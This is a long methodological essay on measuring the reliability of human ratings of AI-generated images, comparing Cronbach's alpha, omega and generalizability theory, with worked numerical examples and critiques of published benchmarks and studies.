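In the example with five raters and four items, the observed variance of an image's average score is 0.615 whether the researcher treats raters and items as random or fixed. If both are random, the signal variance is 0.50 and the reliability is 0.81. If only the items are fixed, the image × item variance counts as signal, and the reliability is 0.525/0.615 = 0.85, which equals the consistency ICC for the average of five raters. If only the raters are fixed, the reliability is 0.58/0.615 = 0.94, which equals Cronbach's alpha for images averaged over five raters.

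Cronbach's alpha and the consistency ICC therefore come from one formula. Researchers who report alpha across items for panel averages are in effect treating these five raters as the only people whose opinion matters, and those who report a consistency ICC are treating the four questions as the only ones that matter. Talbot (2017), in *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure*, similarly argues that alpha probably overstates the reliability of a test for science and maths teachers because it leaves out rater error.

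Treating items as fixed is often reasonable. A team that defines text quality as the average of four named criteria does not want to generalize to other criteria. Treating raters as fixed is harder to defend, for the reasons ten Hove and colleagues give, unless the raters are themselves the audience, such as the three art directors who will choose the poster.

### Ranking generators

A developer who compares generators uses image ratings to measure the generators, not the individual images. The choice of prompts then becomes another source of error, because a generator may do well on the prompts in the test and badly on others.

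Suppose the variance of 0.50 between images consists of 0.10 between generators, 0.10 between prompts and 0.30 for generator × prompt, meaning that one generator is good at portraits and another at street signs. Suppose also that the image × rater part (0.40) splits into 0.05 for generator × rater, 0.05 for prompt × rater and 0.30 for the combination of all three, and that the image × item part (0.10) splits into 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06 in the same way. If every generator gets the same prompts, an easy prompt helps them all equally, so the parts that don't involve the generator drop out. With P prompts, the reliability of a generator's score for ranking is

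generator / (generator + generator × prompt/P + generator × rater/R + generator × item/K + generator × prompt × rater/(P·R) + generator × prompt × item/(P·K) + residual/(P·R·K))

With 10 prompts, five raters and four items, the error terms are 0.03, 0.01, 0.005, 0.006, 0.0015 and 0.001. They add up to 0.0535, more than half of which comes from the choice of prompts, and the reliability is 0.10/0.1535 = 0.65. A team with five times the budget could spend it on items, raters or prompts:

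| Prompts | Raters | Items | Answers per generator | Reliability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 200 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 25 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 5 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.81 |

Adding prompts helps far more than adding items. This advantage depends on the invented figure of 0.30 for generator × prompt, but there is good reason to expect the real value to be large. In educational testing, students' results vary a great deal with the tasks they are given. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calls this the most important empirical result from generalizability theory for tests of performance.

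*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) reports a study in which two trained raters marked four pieces of writing by each of 30 students of Chinese, two stories and two replies to emails. With the writing task fixed, the reliability of one rater was 0.750 for stories and 0.850 for emails. With the task as a random factor, it fell to 0.566 and 0.535. Raters agreed better about the emails, but the email marks were a slightly worse guide to how a student would do on another task. The same could easily happen with images. Raters may agree almost perfectly about which generator drew the better cat, but their ratings may still be a poor guide to which one draws better bicycles.

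Otani and colleagues have direct evidence for images, though they didn't put it in these terms. They drew random sets of captions from their 1,000, 500 times for each set size, and recalculated each generator's average each time. With few captions, the ranges of averages for different generators overlapped heavily. They also collected 60 ratings for each of 13 photographs and 13 Stable Diffusion images for the same captions. When they drew only a few of the 60 ratings, Stable Diffusion occasionally scored higher on alignment than the real photographs.

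Zhaoqianqian and colleagues used similar resampling to compute intervals for the agreement between their human and automatic rankings. Each time, they drew 50 prompts with replacement and kept all nine generators' images and all the ratings for each prompt. The intervals therefore include uncertainty from the choice of prompts, but not from the choice of raters or of the four criteria.

Scores also vary because a generator makes a different picture each time it gets the same prompt, and few studies can measure this source of error. With one image per prompt, researchers can't tell whether a generator is bad at bicycles or happened to produce a poor image. This doesn't matter much for ranking generators, since using more prompts averages out both effects.

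### When each rater sees few images

The formulas above assume that every rater scores every image, which suits a study like Ma, Yang and Chen's, with 12 people and 30 images. In larger studies, each person rates only some of the images. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025), each rater scored 120 of 1,000 drawings for creativity on five criteria, and every drawing appeared in at least 30 of the sets. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), 550 Americans each rated 51 or 52 of 1,374 faces, so each face got about 20 ratings and about 96% of the rater-by-face table is empty.

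If each image has its own five raters, a strict panel pushes its image down the ranking, and the rater component becomes part of the relative error. In the example, the reliability falls from 0.81 to

0.50 / (0.50 + (0.20 + 0.40)/5 + 0.10/4 + (0.05 + 0.20)/20) = 0.50/0.6575 = 0.76

That loss is modest and almost disappears with about 20 raters per image. The study of drawings also reduced the problem for its main comparison by giving every rater a balanced mixture of pictures by artists, by non-artists and from two ways of using Stable Diffusion, so a strict rater lowers the scores of all four groups about equally.

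A ranking of generators can be more reliable when each prompt has a different rater. Suppose 50 people each take one of 50 prompts and rate every generator's image for it on four items. Each generator then gets only 200 answers, but the raters' personal preferences for one generator or another average out over 50 people instead of five. The reliability is 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.81 that five raters reached with 1,000 answers. However, each image has only one rater, so the researchers can't calculate agreement on any image and can't say much about single images.

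Researchers estimate the components from a partly empty table with multilevel models, which fit all the components together using whatever ratings exist. Rocha and colleagues recommend these models for unbalanced data, and Huebner et al. (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, provide a tutorial with code, using ratings of texts by Norwegian schoolchildren. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, randomly deleted 3% of the ratings in a simulated dataset, and no component changed by more than 0.001. This suggests that a few missing ratings matter little, but it is very weak evidence about a table that is 96% empty.

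### Cost and unstable estimates

The usual objection to fully crossed studies is that they are expensive, and that with few raters the estimated variance components can be badly wrong. In Kishore's simulated data, three language models scored 120 short texts with four versions of the instructions. The estimated variance due to some models being stricter than others was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136, which is too wide to use for planning a study. Small samples can also produce negative estimates, although a variance can't be negative. Researchers normally replace them with zero, but *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) warns that a negative estimate means only that the design can't separate that source from noise, and the source may still matter.

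In the same simulation, the interval for how far the models *reordered* the texts ran only from 0.126 to 0.191, around an estimate of 0.154. That estimate used 360 combinations of text and model, while the estimate of strictness used only three models. Similarly, a small image-rating study can estimate the image × rater component quite well even if its estimate of the rater component is useless. If everyone rates every image, the relative reliability doesn't depend on the rater component, so a team with three raters can still plan a ranking of images with that design. The rater component does matter for absolute reliability, and for a ranking in which different images have different raters. A team with three raters probably shouldn't report reliability in either case without an interval, unless it treats the raters as fixed and limits its conclusions to them.

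A generalizability study also takes less work than it seems to, because a team can run a small crossed study first and use it to design a large one in which each rater sees few images. The small study needs more than three raters to estimate the rater component, which affects the ranking in the large one. Ma, Yang and Chen's check took 1,440 answers, and data of that kind would support a generalizability study. A researcher who reports only Cronbach's alpha for panel averages has in effect assumed that the image × rater error is exactly zero, which is a much worse guess than an uncertain estimate.

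It is less clear that components from one group of raters apply to another. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) analysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. For faces, people mostly differed in how much weight they gave to the same qualities. For artworks, 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the majority on whether abstract or figurative pictures were better, but that share was much smaller when a different group judged the same artworks. Either pattern could produce an image × rater component of 0.40, but the average score is much more misleading if a quarter of the audience has the opposite preference. Pilot raters should therefore come from the same pool as raters in the main study, and researchers should look at who disagrees as well as how much.

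## What Cronbach's alpha assumes about the questions

Cronbach's alpha equals the reliability of the score only if the questions meet certain conditions. McNeish (2017), in *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We'll Take It From Here*, lists four: the questions all reflect a single construct, they reflect it equally strongly, their errors are unrelated, and the answers are roughly continuous and normally distributed. Image questionnaires nearly always break at least one of these conditions. Alpha is too low when some questions reflect the construct more strongly than others, and usually too high when errors are related. A second construct can leave alpha high while changing what the score means.

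Researchers rarely check these assumptions. McNeish reviewed 118 studies that reported a scale's reliability in three leading psychology journals between 2014 and 2016, and 92% of them used only Cronbach's alpha. He also cites a review by Crutzen and Peters, in which only 2.4% of health psychology studies gave any information about how many constructs a scale measured.

### Where the assumptions come from

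The variance of a four-item total is the sum of the four item variances and 12 covariances, one for each ordered pair of items. (A covariance is a correlation expressed in the units of the two items, so it equals the correlation when both items have a variance of 1.) When errors are unrelated, two items vary together only because their true scores do, so all 12 covariances count as true variance. Each item's own variance mixes true variance with error, and one answer per item isn't enough to separate them. The formula for Cronbach's alpha therefore uses the average covariance in place of each item's true variance.

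This substitute is never too large. For any two items, the variance of the difference between their true scores is

Var(T₁ − T₂) = Var(T₁) + Var(T₂) − 2 × Cov(T₁, T₂)

and a variance can't be negative, so the two true variances are on average at least as large as the covariance. Averaging over all pairs gives the same result for the whole questionnaire. Cronbach's alpha therefore can't exceed the reliability as long as the errors are unrelated, which is why psychometricians call it a lower bound.

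Cronbach's alpha equals the scale's reliability only if the true scores of any two items differ by the same amount for every image. For example, the true score for "The image is clear and sharp" might always be 0.4 points above that for "The image is pleasant to look at". Psychometricians call such items essentially tau-equivalent, after the Greek letter for the true score. If the first item's true score instead rises by 0.9 points whenever the second's rises by 0.3, the items are only congeneric, meaning that they reflect the same construct with different strengths.

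### Questions of unequal strength

Suppose raters judge photorealism on four statements, each with a variance of 1. "Looks like a real photograph" and "Could have come from a camera" both have a loading of 0.9. "The shadows fall correctly" has a loading of 0.5, because many raters don't look at shadows, and "The background has no odd details" has a loading of 0.3.

Each item's true variance is its loading squared, and the rest is error. The errors are 0.19, 0.19, 0.75 and 0.91, which add up to 2.04. The true variance of the total is the square of the summed loadings, 2.6² = 6.76. The true share is coefficient omega:

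coefficient omega = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances) = 6.76 / (6.76 + 2.04) = 0.77

Cronbach's alpha for the same items is 4/3 × (1 − 4/8.80) = 0.73. Alpha in effect uses the average covariance between items, 0.40, as each item's true variance, but the true variances average 0.49. The average shortfall of 0.09 on each of the four items puts alpha 4 × 0.09/8.80 = 0.04 below the items' reliability.

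This loss is modest for loadings that range from 0.3 to 0.9, but it can be larger. McNeish cites a simulation in which alpha fell short by as much as 20%, so that a true reliability of 0.70 came out in the mid 0.50s. The shortfall is largest for scales with fewer than ten items, which include almost every image questionnaire. The loadings in *Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery*, however, were so similar that omega and alpha would differ by only about 0.001 for a four-item subscale, so this criticism doesn't apply to that paper.

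Weak items can also lower a scale's reliability, which neither coefficient makes obvious. The two strong statements have a reliability of 0.90 by themselves, and adding the other two lowers it to 0.77. A researcher could drop the weak items, but then the score would no longer cover shadows and backgrounds, where a generated image may well go wrong. The researcher could instead give the strong items more weight. McNeish recommends coefficient H for such weighted scores, and here it is also 0.90, because the best weights for the two weak items are close to zero.

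### Errors that two questions share

Errors in image ratings can be related in many ways. Suppose four items measure image quality, each with a variance of 1 and a loading of 0.6. Two are about vivid colours and brightness, and a rater with a dim phone screen marks both down. The other two are about fine detail and texture, and a rater who never zooms in misjudges both. If each of these problems adds an error covariance of 0.2 between the two items it affects, items in the same pair correlate at 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.56 and items in different pairs at 0.36.

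The variance of the total is 4 + 4 × 0.56 + 8 × 0.36 = 9.12, and Cronbach's alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/9.12) = 0.75. But the construct accounts for only 2.4²/9.12 = 0.63 of that variance. Both figures would be 0.69 without the errors shared because of the dim screens and the missing zoom, so these errors raised alpha even though they made the score a worse measure of the construct.

McNeish lists item order, time pressure and mood changes partway through a questionnaire among the causes of related errors. He reports that such errors can make alpha up to 20% too high, although negatively related errors would lower it. In image studies, the most likely cause is near-duplicate wording, as in Visual Verity's alignment items.

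Researchers often can't tell from the ratings alone whether errors are shared. The six correlations in this example would be the same if colour and detail were two separate constructs, each with loadings of 0.75 on its own items and a correlation of 0.64 between them. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would need other evidence, for example from asking half of the raters to use a large monitor and checking whether the extra correlation goes away.

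### Two constructs in one score

Cronbach's alpha can be high even when the items measure two different things. Suppose a researcher writes six items on realism and six on prompt match, then averages all 12. Items on the same subject correlate at 0.6 and items on different subjects at 0.2. Of the 66 pairs, 30 are on the same subject and 36 are not, so the average correlation is (30 × 0.6 + 36 × 0.2)/66 = 0.38. Alpha is then 12 × 0.38/(1 + 11 × 0.38) = 0.88, which most researchers would call good.

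The two constructs correlate at only 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, so many images look real but miss the prompt, or match the prompt but look fake. Alpha doesn't reflect this because, with twelve items, it depends only on their average correlation. Twelve items that all correlated at 0.38 with one another would also give 0.88. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) make this point in general terms in *Part II*, which defends alpha, and conclude that it doesn't measure internal consistency in the sense of items belonging together.

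A questionnaire with six realism items and six alignment items can be split into two halves of six in 462 ways. The implied reliability is 0.92 if each half has three items of each kind, but 0.46 if one half has all the realism items and the other has all the alignment items. Cronbach's alpha averages over all 462 splits, so that last split has almost no effect on it, even though it is the one from which a researcher could see that the two kinds of items may measure different things.

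Cronbach (1951), in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*, advised dividing a test with distinct subtests before applying the formula. Sijtsma and Pfadt give the same advice and recommend factor analysis to find the subsets. In this example, each subscale has a coefficient of 0.90, higher than the 0.88 for all 12 items together. Whether to combine the two subscales into one score is a separate question, as is whether criteria like these reflect a common construct.

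### A long test of unrelated images

Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, calculated the coefficient for made-up tests of different lengths and showed how much it depends on the number of items. *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides a real dataset of human image judgements, collected to test whether image-recognition models see pictures as people do. For one part of the test, online workers looked at cropped or corrupted photographs of ten kinds of mammal, and either named the animal or chose an option for images they couldn't recognise.

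Lee and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong. The right answer was the original animal if more than half of the workers had recognised it, and otherwise the "unrecognizable" option. They treated the images as items and got a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88 for 100 images, which they took as support for having at least 100 images in each category of the test.

Solving 0.88 = 100r/(1 + 99r) gives an average correlation of about 0.07 between two images, so a worker who recognised a blurred bear was hardly more likely than anyone else to recognise a darkened giraffe. With the same correlation, four images would give a coefficient of 0.23, the 25 real test images that each worker saw would give 0.65, and 200 images would give 0.94. Lee and colleagues note that a value above 0.9 might mean that a test has redundant questions, but a 200-image test would exceed 0.9 even with an average correlation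 of only 0.07.

The published calculation also has an error. It gives the sum of the variances of the 100 images as 127.134, but an answer marked 0 or 1 can't have a variance above about 0.25, so the sum can't be much more than 25. Each worker also classified only 35 images, ten of which were decoys, and the paper doesn't explain how the calculation handled the missing answers. The correlation of 0.07 doesn't depend on these variances, because it follows from the alpha of 0.88 and the number of images.

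Even a correct value would not show whether 100 images are enough to compare models, which is what Lee and colleagues needed to know. The rows are workers, so a high coefficient means that the test separates workers who are good at recognising damaged pictures from those who aren't. Lee and colleagues also applied the result to the categories with clear pictures, reasoning that those are easier. But if everyone recognises the clear pictures, the answers have no variance and Cronbach's alpha can't be calculated.

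Their other checks are more useful. Each image got 134 answers, chance-corrected agreement between workers was 0.80, and workers who saw the same images twice agreed with themselves at 0.91. High agreement also helps explain the low correlation, because workers who mostly give the same answers have few stable differences between them that could make answers correlate across images.

### Answers in a few steps

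Raters using a five-point scale can't express small differences, and most of them choose 4 or 5 when the generator is good. Coarse answers weaken the correlations between items, so Cronbach's alpha is lower than it would be with a finer scale.

Restricting raters to yes/no answers can lower Cronbach's alpha. Suppose raters have finely graded opinions on four items, and these opinions are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.6 between each pair of items. With graded answers, alpha would be 0.86. If raters can only say yes or no, and half of them say yes to each item, the correlation between answers falls to 0.41 and alpha to 0.74.

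Ordinal versions of the coefficient try to undo this by using the polychoric correlation, an estimate of how strongly the underlying opinions correlate. The method assumes that the opinions follow a normal distribution and estimates the cut-off points at which raters switch from one answer to the next, such as from "neutral" to "agree". It then finds the correlation that best reproduces the observed answers. In the yes/no example, it would recover the correlation of 0.6, and ordinal alpha would be 0.86.

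The main objection to this is that 0.86 is the reliability of an average of the opinions behind the yes and no answers, which researchers don't have. They average the answers themselves, and that average has a reliability of 0.74. The method also assumes that the opinions are normally distributed, which no one can observe directly and which is hard to believe for some image items. For example, most hands in a set of images may have five fingers and a few may have six, so opinions about whether the fingers are wrong would not follow a bell curve. And if no rater ever uses the bottom two points of a scale, the ratings contain no information about where the cut-offs for those points lie.

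Categorical omega avoids the main objection because it estimates the reliability of the sum of the answers people actually gave. It does this by fitting a factor model to the underlying opinions, and here the result is again 0.74. *Reliability*, a note from the makers of the statistics program Mplus, calls this a reasonable approach when there are few answer options.

McNeish reports that methodologists differ on how many response options a question needs before its ratings can be treated as continuous. One recommendation is five for factor models in general, and another is seven for Cronbach's alpha. The usual five-point image scale meets the first but not the second, and if nearly all the ratings are 4s and 5s, it is in practice a two-point scale. Averaging over raters before calculating alpha helps, because the mean of three five-point ratings can take 13 values.

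### Total and hierarchical omega

Critics of Cronbach's alpha usually recommend omega instead. *Scale quality* (2017), a paper in a health psychology journal, calls alpha inadequate for judging either reliability or validity, and says researchers should present a factor analysis before any coefficient. But omega is a family of coefficients, and their values depend on the factor model.

Total omega is the proportion of the total score's variance that comes from all the common factors, including those shared by only some items. Hierarchical omega includes only the general factor that runs through all the items. For the 12 items on realism and alignment, the total score has a variance of 62.4. A general factor can account for 0.2 × 144 = 28.8 of this. Factors shared only within the realism items or only within the alignment items account for another 28.8, and the remaining 4.8 is error. Total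 omega is therefore (28.8 + 28.8)/62.4 = 0.92, while hierarchical omega is 28.8/62.4 = 0.46.

If the researcher calls the 12-item average "image quality", the relevant figure is 0.46, because less than half of the variance in the score reflects what realism and alignment have in common. That figure assumes that both groups of items reflect the general factor equally. The correlations alone can't determine it when there are only two groups, so a researcher who wants hierarchical omega should have at least three groups of items.

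A researcher who forced a single factor with equal loadings onto the 12 items would get an omega of 0.88, the same as Cronbach's alpha. Likewise, a one-factor model of the four items with shared errors gives 0.75, because it treats the errors as uncorrelated. To get 0.63, the researcher has to include the two error covariances, which requires knowing about the screens and the zooming beforehand. Replacing alpha with omega therefore doesn't help if the researcher hasn't looked at the structure of the questionnaire.

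McNeish notes that two widely used packages for the statistics program R, MBESS and psych, both calculate an "omega total" but give different values for the same data. The version in psych allows for several minor factors besides the general one and is usually higher. Flora's (2020) tutorial, *Your Coefficient Alpha Is Probably Wrong, but Which Coefficient Omega Is Right?*, advises researchers to choose the version that fits the factor model of the construct they want to measure. An image study that reports "omega = 0.92" should also describe the factor model, because the value depends on it.

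### Whether a lower bound is good enough

Critics of Cronbach's alpha argue that it is almost always wrong because equal loadings are rare. Sijtsma and Pfadt agree that equal loadings are rare but don't think this matters much, since no model fits real data perfectly, including the factor models behind omega. If the items measure roughly one thing, alpha is only a little lower than the reliability, and Sijtsma and Pfadt see this as a mild safeguard against overestimating it. An estimate that errs on the low side can be useful because people who publish a test or an image benchmark want its reliability to look high.

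Their example of when Cronbach's alpha fails is a total of shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. Each of the three would come out nearly the same if someone measured it again, so the total is highly reliable, but the three are unrelated, so alpha is close to 0. Alpha is still a correct lower bound on the reliability, but it is too low to be useful. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) add in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* that classical test theory, the model of true scores and errors, allows every item to measure something different, so reliability in that sense doesn't require a common construct.

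This also explains their answer about shared errors. Like Ana's taste for saturated colours in a panel that stays the same, a rater's dim screen would have the same effect every time, so in classical test theory it belongs to the true score and isn't an error at all. What remains as error is unrelated by definition, and the lower bound holds. The three examples in numbers:

| Items | Share from one construct common to all items | Cronbach's alpha | Share that would recur |
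|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealism, unequal strength | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Image quality, dim screens and no zooming | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Realism and alignment together | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Cronbach's alpha is lower than the value in the last column in every row, as the theorem requires. The 0.81 assumes that the errors remaining after the screens and the zooming are pure noise. Alpha is higher than the construct's share in two of the three rows, which is what the critics object to. Both sides have the mathematics right but mean different things by reliability.

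The critics' meaning is usually the one that matters for image ratings. A researcher who calls a score "image quality" is making a claim about the construct, and people who later look at the images will have other screens. No one plans to repeat the study with the same people on the same phones. But Sijtsma and Pfadt are right that the remedy is a better procedure or an explicit model of the unwanted influence, and they recommend omega for researchers who choose to model it.

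Underestimating reliability makes the usual correction for unreliable ratings too large, as Sijtsma and Pfadt acknowledge. The effect is small in the photorealism example, where a correlation of 0.50 between the ratings and an automatic metric becomes 0.59 when corrected with Cronbach's alpha and 0.57 with omega. Low reliability values can also lead researchers to delete useful items.

The greatest lower bound is the lowest reliability compatible with the observed covariances. In theory it is closer than alpha to the true reliability, but Sijtsma and Pfadt report simulations in which it and a related coefficient overestimated reliability in 78% to 100% of samples.

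*Coefficient Alpha*, a review of publishing habits and official guidelines by Doval, Viladrich and Angulo-Brunet, describes alpha as re-emerging as an acceptable option after the move towards omega. In small image studies, the choice between alpha and omega may matter less than the number of images. Kelley and Pornprasertmanit (2016) recommend reporting a confidence interval with any reliability coefficient. With four items and 20 images, an alpha of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 0.9, far wider than the gap between 0.73 and 0.77.

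In his original paper, Cronbach also interpreted alpha in a way that doesn't require equal loadings, as an estimate of the correlation between two random samples of items from the same large pool. With this interpretation, the 0.73 in the photorealism example estimates how strongly scores on these four statements would correlate with scores on four others from the pool, some with strong loadings and some with weak ones. This is equivalent to treating the items as random in generalizability theory. In his last paper (2004), quoted in the reference book *Educational Measurement* (2026), Cronbach recalled that psychologists paid almost no attention to the difference between a sample and a population before 1951, and only began to write about sampling items some years later.

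Image researchers write their statements, often in one sitting, rather than drawing them at random, and nobody has a list of everything that could count as photorealism. Alpha's forecast therefore applies to the pool the statements seem to come from. If the statements are near-duplicates, that pool contains only more versions of the same sentence.

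## Whether separate criteria should be added into one score

Cronbach's alpha and the one-factor version of omega suit questions whose answers all reflect the same property. If a generator's pictures become more realistic, raters should agree more strongly both that a picture "looks like a real photograph" and that it "could have come from a camera". But quality is often made up of separate parts that aren't interchangeable. A good poster needs correct spelling, a sensible layout and the right colours, and a generator can improve its spelling without improving its layout.

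### Signs and ingredients

Psychometricians call a set of questions reflective if the answers reflect one underlying attribute, and formative if the criteria together form the attribute. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, write the two models roughly like this:

reflective: answer to question i = λᵢ × construct + errorᵢ

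formative: construct = γ₁ × criterion 1 + γ₂ × criterion 2 + … + remainder

Here λ is a question's loading, γ is a criterion's weight, and the remainder is whatever else affects the construct. Their example of a reflective construct is melancholia, which shows up as tiredness and low mood, so a patient who recovers should improve on both. Their formative example is life stress, which consists of events such as divorce and losing a job. Both events count even if they don't happen to the same people.

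Formative criteria can have any correlation with one another, so a low Cronbach's alpha doesn't indicate a problem with them. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, a standard for health questionnaires, reports that its expert panel agreed internal consistency is irrelevant to such items. *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention* reports a negative alpha for eight questions about different barriers to reporting side effects. The researchers had classed the questions as a formative index beforehand and didn't treat the value as a defect.

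A high alpha is not a strength either. In *TextCanvasBench*, the two weakest of the nine generators ranked eighth and ninth on all four criteria, in both languages. Like GLIDE in Aziz and colleagues' study, these two make the criteria correlate even though spelling and layout are different skills.

Treating an index as a scale can lead to "construct drift". Kruasom (2026) uses this term in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* for cases where researchers drop items that correlate weakly with the rest but keep the old name for what is left. Aziz and colleagues may have done this when they deleted the item about visible artifacts. They lost little if that item was just one more sign of image quality, but they changed what their score means if freedom from defects is part of quality.

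One test is whether a criterion can change while the others stay the same. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues edited 24 images and rescored them automatically. Swapping pieces of text so that the words no longer matched the right things lowered the score for correct associations by 100 points and the score for correct text by only 0.2. Changing a title's colour lowered the colour score by 94.8 points and left the association score unchanged. These criteria behave like separate components of image quality.

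Researchers should decide whether a combined score is formative before they calculate alpha. Otherwise, they could use the label to excuse a low alpha caused by a badly written scale. Even for a formative score, they need to check that raters agree on each criterion, because an index made from unreliable ratings is unreliable too.

Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, argues that the ideas behind formative measurement are hard to defend. Kruasom summarises the objection as a concern that the approach may confuse a construct with its causes, and responds by asking whether the construct exists apart from the criteria. If "text quality" just means the average of four marks, it is a composite score that the researcher defines. There is then no true set of weights to discover, and the researcher has to defend how the marks are combined.

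### Clear drawings of false anatomy

Duggan, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, provide a good example of what a total can conceal. They asked six generators for labelled pictures of the surgical approach to five common hand conditions, 50 times each, which made 1,500 images. A hand surgery fellow, a resident and a medical student scored each image 0, 1 or 2 on five criteria:

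- legible labels
- detail and clarity
- realistic and accurate anatomy
- the right surgical site
- no fabricated anatomy

The total was out of 10. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.772, which the researchers call substantial.

DALL·E's images averaged 2.00 for detail and clarity, with a standard deviation of 0.00, and those from DeepSeek, Gemini and Midjourney averaged 1.99. The scoring guide describes this criterion as "Not a grade of realism or accuracy". The anatomy was poor, with at least some invented structures in 1,497 of the 1,500 images (99.8%).

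The next table averages each generator's total over the five conditions and then takes clarity out.

| | Total (of 10) | Clarity (of 2) | Other four criteria (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E | 5.74 | 2.00 | 3.74 |
| Gemini | 4.29 | 1.99 | 2.30 |
| DeepSeek | 4.14 | 1.99 | 2.15 |
| Midjourney | 3.20 | 1.99 | 1.21 |
| Stable Diffusion | 3.18 | 1.82 | 1.36 |
| Craiyon | 1.67 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

Clarity accounts for 62% of Midjourney's total and puts Midjourney very slightly ahead of Stable Diffusion, which scored higher on the other four criteria combined.

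Adding the marks lets a point for clarity make up for a point lost on anatomy. Suppose one image has perfect clarity, labels and surgical site (2 each), but misplaced structures (1) and invented tendons throughout (0). It would misinform a patient, yet it scores 7, while a blurry image (0) with some label errors (1), an uncentred site (1) and entirely correct anatomy (2 and 2) scores 6.

The comparison with a perfect picture had a different problem. The researchers assumed a control score of 10, and every generator scored significantly below it except DALL·E on Dupuytren contracture, a condition that bends the fingers towards the palm (P = 0.10). DALL·E's average there was 6.87 (standard deviation 1.35), more than three points below the control. The researchers used a rank-based test, which considers the order of the scores but not the size of the gaps. The lack of a significant difference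 is not evidence that these pictures were nearly as good as a proper medical illustration.

### Criteria that every image passes

Every DALL·E image scores 2 for clarity, the highest possible score. A criterion with no variance can't raise Cronbach's alpha. Its covariance with every other criterion is also zero, so adding it changes neither the sum of the item variances nor the variance of the total. Only the factor k/(k − 1) changes, falling from 4/3 to 5/4. If the other four criteria had an alpha of 0.80, adding clarity would lower it to 0.80 × (5/4)/(4/3) = 0.75.

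Adding 2 to every score does not change the reliability of the total, because it affects neither the true variance nor the error. A researcher who deletes items to raise alpha would still drop clarity, and might also drop a criterion that every image fails. That would be a serious mistake if the criterion checked for fabricated anatomy.

A criterion can be at its ceiling for some generators but not others. Clarity still separates Craiyon, at 1.14, from the others. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety test for language models, similarly notes that a saturated test may still measure weaker models well.

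Whole benchmarks can reach a ceiling too. On the Chinese part of LongText-Bench, an older test of text in images, GLM-Image scores 0.979 out of 1 and GPT-Image-2 0.983. On *TextCanvasBench* with Chinese prompts, they score 0.729 and 0.914. *TextCanvasBench* scores also cover layout and meaning, so the wider gap doesn't come only from harder prompts.

### The equal weights in TextCanvasBench

Zhaoqianqian and colleagues use equal weights for both the automatic score and the human ratings. They don't explain why or test other weights. Their sensitivity analysis concerns checks that the automatic judge couldn't resolve.

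The human and automatic rankings have a correlation of 0.983, but both use the same weights, so the correlation doesn't justify that choice of weights. It shows that the automatic score reproduces the human one when both count well-formed letters as much as correct meaning.

Equal weights don't give the criteria equal influence on the ranking either. With English prompts, the nine generators' scores span 48 points for letter shapes and 91 for meaning, so meaning separates the generators more. The researchers publish all four scores next to the average, so readers can apply their own weights.

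### Profiles, minimums and weighted totals

The simplest alternative is to publish a profile, with one score per criterion and no total. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a test of translating the text inside images, reports its three dimensions this way. A profile keeps information that a total loses, since four criteria scored from 1 to 5 allow 625 combinations of scores but only 17 totals.

In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Long, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked generators to redraw a room as it would look after the camera moved. The system that followed the camera instructions best, with 0.847 out of 1, scored only 0.481 for keeping the scene intact, lower than eight of the others. A profile of separate scores shows this difference, but someone who has to pick one generator must still weigh the criteria, perhaps without noticing what weights they are using.

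A minimum suits cases where a high score on one criterion can't make up for a failure on another. *InfoSceneBench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 generator configurations on images such as receipts, flowcharts and posters. An automatic judge scored each image from 0 to 100 on text, visual attributes, layout and the logic of the information. On average, 33.42% of images reached 90 on a given criterion, but only 11.26% reached it on all four. GPT Image 2 had the highest overall average, 93.61, yet only 55.87% of its images reached 90 on all four criteria.

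Requiring an image to meet a minimum score on every criterion can reject good images because of rating errors. If a judge correctly passes a good image on each criterion 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, an image that deserves to pass all four criteria will do so only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time. Each added criterion lowers that figure, so researchers should save minimums for faults that make an image unusable.

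A researcher who uses a weighted total decides how much a strength on one criterion can offset a weakness on another. *UltraText Bench* (2026) gives 60% of the weight to correct and complete text, 30% to clarity, and 5% each to layout and fit with the scene. A 10-point lead in correct and complete text therefore offsets a 20-point deficit in clarity. The same lead would offset a 120-point deficit in layout, which is more than the scale has.

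Avila and colleagues review several ways to set such weights. Researchers can rely on theory or expert consensus, or work out the weights from people's choices between pairs of options. For the hand pictures, people might choose between a sharp drawing with an invented tendon and a blurry one without it. Surgeons and patients might well choose differently, and Avila and colleagues note that it isn't settled whose preferences should count.

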